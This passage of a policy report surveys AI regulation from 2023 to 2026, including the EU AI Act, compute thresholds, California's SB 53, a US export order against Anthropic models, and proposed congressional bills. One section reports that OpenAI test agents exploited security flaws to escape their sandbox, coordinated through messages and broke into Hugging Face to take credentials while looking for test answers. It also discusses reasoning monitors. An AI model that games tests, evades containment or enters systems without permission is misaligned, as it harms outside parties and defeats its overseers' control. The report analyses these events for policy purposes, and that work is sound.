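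The actions of other large developers don't fit a simple split between incumbents and newcomers. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, yet they signed the letter. They joined after people noticed their absence, which looks a little like the fear of disapproval that Kuran and Sunstein describe. OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on responsibility for AI disasters (Munis, 2026). In September, Anthropic supported AI safety provisions in Massachusetts that OpenAI and Google opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

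In October, Anthropic drew the opposite criticism over a leaked draft of a federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But it would first have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer. Outside evaluators of models could certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the language that would override state laws. He also said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was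 Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The draft is evidence that Anthropic wants rules it can accept, as Stigler would expect of any company. But it does little to show that Anthropic wants rules too strict for its rivals, because a bill that makes models hard to block would protect the rivals' models too.

The export-control order of June 2026 also complicates the charge, because the government took Anthropic's best models offline for nearly three weeks. Some technologists blamed the company's constant warnings, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The Financial Times counted 5 words about risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 from Anthropic and Amodei that year, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive. If the technologists are right, Anthropic helped create an alarm it could not control. Constantin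 (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that in June the company had made much the same case for access as the letter it later declined to sign.

### Which theory explains most

Schneider and Ingram's theory best explains who bears the burden. It fits the hackers, the sex workers and the researchers, and it can partly accommodate the June order. Anthropic was powerful but had fallen out with the administration, much like the rich or the big unions in the theory, and the restriction was short. Yandle's theory is more useful for working out who gains and why a rule lasts. Kuran and Sunstein are better on timing. Every theory has at least one case that it struggles to explain:

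| Theory | Difficult case |
|---|---|
| Stigler | Encryption export controls, which software companies opposed for years |
| Cohen | The Tylenol packaging rule, a quick response to public fear that singled out no group |
| Yandle | Britain's dog bans, from which no business obviously profited |
| Higgs | The expiry of the US assault weapons ban |
| Schneider and Ingram | The Montreal Protocol's limits on large chemical companies |
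| Kuran and Sunstein | Encryption controls, which did not begin with a public scare |
| Sunstein on probability | The FDA's decision not to ban capsules despite repeated poisonings |

People who run AI agents at home do not yet have a settled public image. If an outbreak made them look like reckless hackers, Schneider and Ingram's theory would predict harsh rules for them, even if the agents had escaped from a company. People who were sincerely afraid could then support a ban on running agents at home, and firms that sell hosted agents could support it for commercial reasons.

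## The first AI rules, 2023 to 2025, and the risks they addressed

The first rules on modern AI, which governments made between 2023 and 2025, mainly regulated companies, usually over privacy, fake sexual images or harm to children. They did not single out people who run agents at home, and only a few concerned disasters that a very capable model might cause. Each rule has to be judged by its own aim, so a law against fake nude photographs isn't misdirected just because it would do nothing about a self-copying agent.

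### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It also objected that OpenAI had not explained how it used the data and did not check users' ages. The missing age checks were pivotal, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023). OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without personal data, so it blocked Italian users, although the order did not formally ban the chatbot.

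Some users got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that Italians made more use of tools for evading internet restrictions.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the suspension ended. The conditions included a public notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age gate. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The order did more for privacy than for children, because the age gate relied on the age users entered. The Garante asked for a plan to add stronger checks later.

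The hasty suspension led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, but the formal case lasted until 2026 and left no penalty in place. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead privacy authority in Europe nine months before the fine. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final action of its kind against generative AI in Europe.

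### A US reporting rule that lasted 15 months

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, after months of public warnings about AI but no particular incident. Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David, according to the Associated Press. Reagan had seen *WarGames* there 40 years earlier.

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests, including any tests for "self-replication or propagation". Owners of computing clusters had to report any above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that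 threshold would need at least 10⁶ seconds, about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

These duties applied before a model's release, so they could have given officials early warning of a model able to cause a rogue AI outbreak. But they did not require a company to fix any problems it found. They also came from an executive order, which a later president could revoke, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift since then from AI safety to AI security. Under a June 2026 order, the government asks companies to submit models voluntarily and selects the models by classified tests of their hacking ability, not by the computing power used in training.

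### Europe's late addition

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and left most others alone. It had no category that fit well for a model that could write a poem, screen job applicants and help with a chemistry problem. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, pointed out this gap in August 2021, as it recalls in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. ChatGPT's success then made the gap politically impossible to ignore.

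The European Parliament added requirements for general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act in June 2023. That November, *Byte by byte* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's study of lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping such requirements out. The following month, however, negotiators agreed to include some.

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. A code of practice published in July 2025 names loss of control as one of the systemic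 risks to assess.

These duties were a late addition to the Act. They began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for high-risk uses, which made up much of the original design, will apply later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

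### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Legislators use training compute, the total number of operations in training, because companies can estimate it in advance. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until after it has been trained. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text read in training

Tokens are the pieces of text a model is trained on, and they are usually shorter than a word. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit but below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European limit. DeepSeek built R1,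 the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, on top of V3.

Limits like these go out of date partly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of about five to fourteen months. The table applies the central estimate to a model that would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order.

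| Date | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| June 2024 | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| October 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| June 2026 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Within three years, a company could build an equally capable model without reaching either limit.

The other reason is that models now do more of their computing after training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. If such a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses roughly 100 times as much computing power on the question, but the amount used to train it stays the same. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites an OpenAI researcher who compared the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency.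 That figure comes from a company that sells the method, but even a tenfold gain would let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations perform like one above the American limit. The smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that limit, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled what to count. A training run may fail and restart, or a model may learn from text that took computing power to generate with another model. The European Commission has said that when a company makes a smaller model from a larger one, the larger model's training counts toward deciding whether the smaller one is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Act's preamble also says that the limit should change with the technology (European Commission, *Recital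 111*), an instruction that the 40-bit limit on encryption exports lacked.

How much these faults matter depends on what the threshold triggers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend compute thresholds for duties such as registration, where catching a model by mistake mostly means that a company fills in unnecessary forms. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because officials may never hear of it. A ban based on compute would have both faults, and each error would do much more harm.

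### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to publish safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. No disaster of that kind had occurred, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wanted rules based on evidence, and warned that smaller models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered. The release of o1-mini that month supported his warning about smaller models, but that was a reason to extend the bill to more models rather than veto it.

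Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers.

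SB 53 addresses the conditions behind a rogue AI outbreak more directly than the privacy and deepfake laws do, because it covers loss of control and applies inside the company. But it mostly requires disclosure, so a developer can still run a dangerous test if its published plan allows it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

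### DeepSeek on government phones

DeepSeek's chatbot app became popular within days of R1's release in January 2025. The Garante, which had suspended ChatGPT, ordered a block on DeepSeek the same month. Taiwan, Australia and several American states, starting with Texas, barred it from government devices. South Korea stopped new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. In December, the annual US defense law required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

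Officials worried that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to servers in China. Banning the app on government devices addressed that risk well and placed no burden on ordinary people. The ban had the usual weakness of a list-based rule, since another Chinese app could collect the same data. The bans did not generally stop people from running DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own computers, but those copies need not send anything to China. Rules that also cover the models, as the Pentagon's does, need a different justification, such as the possibility that the models write code with hidden flaws.

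### Fake nudes and chatbot companions

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used AI to make nude pictures of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and other girls from ordinary photographs, and shared them. Berry campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

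The criminal part addresses the harm directly, whichever program made the picture. The removal rule is broader. Digital rights groups warned that sites would delete lawful pictures rather than risk missing the deadline, and that people could send false requests to silence critics. SESTA-FOSTA had a similar effect on cautious American websites. However, an image is easier to identify than sex trafficking, and a mistaken deletion does less damage than closing a whole site.

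The American law doesn't regulate the AI tools themselves, but the EU's Digital Omnibus bans AI apps that make nude images of real people without their consent, along with AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. It can prevent a picture from being made, whereas a removal request comes after classmates have seen it. People can still run image models privately, so the ban and removal requests work better together.

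Laws on companion chatbots followed the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the site Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Both families sued. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement and also makes companies remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

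The reminder is the weaker measure because it would never reach a child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night, and it depends on the company knowing the user's age. The rules on suicidal conversations address the cause more directly, but they still let companies design chatbots that encourage dependence. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would in effect ban minors from using such tools, including useful ones.

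### What the states passed

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. By July, 38 states had adopted around 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted only bills likely to affect private companies' AI and found 210, of which about 20 passed. Common subjects were deepfakes, chatbots, health care and government use of AI.

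Only two of the year's laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027), were mainly about catastrophic risks from frontier models. They made up at most 2 percent of the total. The rest were not necessarily misdirected, since deepfakes were already hurting people and no frontier model had caused a catastrophe. But the number of AI laws a country has is a poor measure of its protection against loss of control. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that they emphasized benefits over risks and treated many risks briefly.

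The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such rules, and that December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Rules on uses, models or companies

A rule on uses might require an employer to check its hiring software for bias, while a rule on models might require tests of any model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that neither kind of rule suits the dangers of frontier AI, and that governments should instead regulate the few companies that develop it. They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

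They object to rules on uses mainly because a user cannot find or fix a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training. Such rules also affect many more people. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans for AI that influenced decisions about jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered a business that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Texas passed a much narrower law instead.

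Rules on models miss dangers that come from the rest of the company. A spy might steal a training method, or a developer might combine hundreds of small models into a powerful system. Rules on companies could cover these cases, along with internal deployment, and would not need to define when an updated model becomes a new one. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labor law.

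Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who can cause harm, and they have no "very good answer" to that. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and the price of the chips, but it suggests that a developer could keep its spending well under $1 billion. Rules on companies are therefore better suited to an outbreak that begins in a frontier developer's own systems than to one that begins with a downloaded model. SB 53 is already a compromise, since it combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

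### Waiting for evidence

Newsom's demand for evidence had credible support. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers argued that policies requiring a large commitment from government should meet a high standard of proof. That year NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended monitoring them instead.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Past success can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more research with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and note that five of the 17 researchers had business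 ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues' more useful point is that different rules need different amounts of evidence. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban on a type of model, but it is a poor reason to postpone rules that make companies register models, report incidents or document their tests, because those rules produce the missing evidence. NTIA's advice to monitor first is compatible with this. Casper and colleagues probably understate the cost when they call unnecessary paperwork a negligible risk, since fixed costs can ruin a small developer. A revenue test like SB 53's removes most of that objection.

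One paper lists 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for studying AI. None of the seven governments it examined fully required developers to have independent outsiders assess their most advanced systems.

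## Government responses to AI agent incidents in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for examining advanced AI models before release. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. Both measures concerned models that companies offer to outsiders, but the most serious incident that summer came mainly from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

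### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a process through which a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. The order specified that this process did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities.

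On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, which the company had released to the public that week, and the related Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model in any country. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

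The letter did not explain the danger. It cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a congresswoman asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied that the decision was based on a telephone call.

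Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had told the company about one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the weakness. Krikorian pointed out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that nothing on the public record showed who was right.

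On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls a few days later. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable 5 was available again on July 1, after 19 days.

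### The defenders' objection

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). People familiar with Amazon's complaint said it concerned "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams write these to understand what to fix, so a model that would not produce them would be less useful to defenders. The signatories also argued that other models had the same ability. Their examples, listed in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

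Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites some evidence for this. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated multi-step attack, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and an early version of Mythos in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and neither was the model the government restricted. Krikorian accepts that the rivals may not have matched Mythos and that the order may have bought some time.

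Mozilla had a stake in the argument because it had used the early version of Mythos to fix 271 bugs in a single release of its Firefox browser. Krikorian also reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in other free software, and developers had patched 97 of them, about 6 percent. If repairs were already that far behind, losing a flaw-finding tool for 19 days may have done less harm than the letter's signatories feared. The loss would have mattered more to teams that used the model to write the repairs.

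The order was overbroad. It was meant to restrict foreigners, but it cut off every American customer, much as the encryption controls of the 1990s left many Americans with weak browsers. It probably had little effect on attackers, since they could turn to other models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Lutnick had instead sent a private notice to one company, and Kessler confirmed that such notices do not need approval from the other departments that review export licenses.

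The order also put pressure on companies to join a process that was officially voluntary. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the process. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump, warns that a president could secretly favor a political ally or punish a critic. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants public disclosure and court review.

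### Models under test break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its network. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, which caused most of the trouble. The models worked as agents in a test environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests in order to measure their full ability.

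In a test called ExploitGym, agents had to find answers by breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They used security flaws to reach the internet, left messages for one another and divided up the work. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke into its systems over the weekend of July 11. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

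The agents took some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. Most of the agents had already found a correct answer by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

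The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's network, but their activity was not self-sustaining. It depended on tests that OpenAI was running, and the company could stop those tests and restrict access to the research model. Hugging Face had already removed the agents from its network.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to prevent the break-in. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how much this mattered. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal system. The security team closed one known route that the agents had used, removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. By July 8, the agents had found another way out. The repair addressed only a symptom, because the agents still had the same impossible tasks and were not effectively monitored.

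After the breach, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. It also extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

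The Hugging Face breach was one of several such incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a hacking test. OpenAI and Google disclosed that month that their models had also broken into outside systems or probed them without permission, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The targets in OpenAI's case included US and Australian government websites.

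### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face had to examine a record of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the record never left the company's network.

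Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in telling this story. But it advised other companies only to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and did not argue against safeguards in general. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) said that no leading developer offered genuine investigators a reliable way to get past the safeguards. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives approved defenders wider access. Approving defenders in advance could solve much of the problem, though it would not help a small firm that first hears of such a program on the day of an attack.

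Open-weight models also help attackers. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose descriptions advertised a lack of safeguards, and said people had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and download counts do not show what people used the models for. Still, the figures suggest that a determined attacker does not need to remove the safeguards from a hosted model, because models without safeguards are already available.

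### Why testing before release missed the breach

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used the breach to criticize the government's whole approach. Toner (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that pre-release tests fail to cover the long period when a company uses its best models internally.

The two main models in the breach both support Toner's argument. The research model had no release date, so an examination in the 30 days before release would never have happened. GPT-5.6 Sol had just gone through the government's informal approval, but that approval concerned the product customers would use, and in the July tests the model ran without many of the product's safeguards. OpenAI later found that its normal instructions and controls could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during ExploitGym, so a model that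 is acceptable as a product can still be dangerous when tested without them.

Toner adds that no policy then in force would have required either company to tell the government about the breach. California's SB 53, for example, makes a loss of control reportable only if it injures or kills someone. As a first step, Toner suggests running the existing safety tests on each company's best internal models regularly, perhaps every three months. Governments could later copy practices from banking, where some regulators work permanently inside the largest banks, or from biology, where laboratories must meet stricter standards to handle more dangerous organisms.

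Officials could have learned about the research model through regular tests. But the tests might not have prevented the breach, because it happened during a safety test. The rules would also have to cover how companies run such tests, and Toner's comparison with biological laboratories is more useful for that than the quarterly schedule.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several laws, some of which they had drafted before the breach.

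| Proposal | Trigger | Target | Main requirement | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | General concern, before the breach | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky | Report dangerous behavior, abilities and thefts within 7 days | In a House committee from June 25 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Sponsors cited the breach, but the draft is older | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very expensive hosted models | Be able to slow or shut down models, and report incidents within 15 days | Introduced July 23 |
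| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk in general | Developers of the largest models that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish and follow a risk plan, with a yearly outside audit | In House committees from July 23 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The breach and similar incidents | Businesses and federal agencies that use agents | Have NIST write standards for finding and stopping unauthorized agents | Introduced September 9 |
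| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Fear of superintelligent AI | Developers of the most advanced AI | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced in September, not law in December |

In the Senate, Mark Warner proposed a bill on AI agents, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed one on liability, and another draft would create a duty of care. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly, according to Lau and colleagues, and Congress ended the month without passing any binding safeguards.

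Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident, and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. Lieu argues, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The June order supports his argument, because Anthropic received no clear explanation and had no established way to contest the order. Under the bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court.

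But the bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach, because it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, but the sponsors could simply have changed the wording.

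Klonick blames the breach on poor containment and objects that a kill switch is a remedy for an overly powerful machine. A shutdown power is also of little use until somebody notices the problem. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time, but its security team did not discover the full extent of the activity until July 19, about a week after the break-in. Klonick would require companies to report incidents, pay for harm to third parties and let outsiders audit their containment.

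Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require companies to report attempts by a model to escape oversight or enter systems without permission. Its exception for tests is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It applies only if the test was designed to produce the behavior, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to produce hacking but not an attack on another company, so it would probably have had to report the breach. The government generally couldn't use a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it. That should make companies more candid, but officials who learn of a dangerous practice from a report might need other evidence to act against it.

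The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte, addresses internal deployment most directly. Developers would have to explain in their risk plans how they decide whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. The bill also counts any loss of control as a critical incident, with no exception for tests. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would face further assessments by licensed outsiders.

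The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the bill, officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. This is a weakness because training keeps getting more efficient, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering equally dangerous models.

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns the organizations that use agents more than the companies that train models, although Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) links it to the summer's incidents. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), says that most organizations cannot tell how many unauthorized agents are running on their systems or who built them. Good standards could help a company like Hugging Face detect an intruder sooner, but they would not change how a developer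 tests its models unless the developer applied them to its own laboratory.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further than the other bills by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Either version would restrict the development of dangerous models, which the bills on agents do not address. However, the effect of a ban based on traits depends heavily on how well lawmakers define them.

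### Pauses, an accord and state action

The companies acted before Congress did. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea but did not make the commitment.

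On September 25 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions were expensive, so they were more than a gesture, but they were easy to reverse. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company could also end the pause on its own, and The New York Times reported on September 29 that its executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests in order to keep releases on schedule.

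A voluntary slowdown also exposes developers to antitrust claims. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated one. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem.

On September 29 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, although he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier in the month. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These promises concern what happens inside a company, so they address the cause of the July breach better than the June framework did. But the accord is voluntary, and its value depends on whether the auditors can see internal tests and publish unfavorable findings.

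State governments pursued binding measures. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In September California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. These laws are relevant to hacking incidents because both the accord and the FRONTIER Act would rely on outside auditors, and someone has to check that those auditors are competent.

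### Hobbyists or frontier companies?

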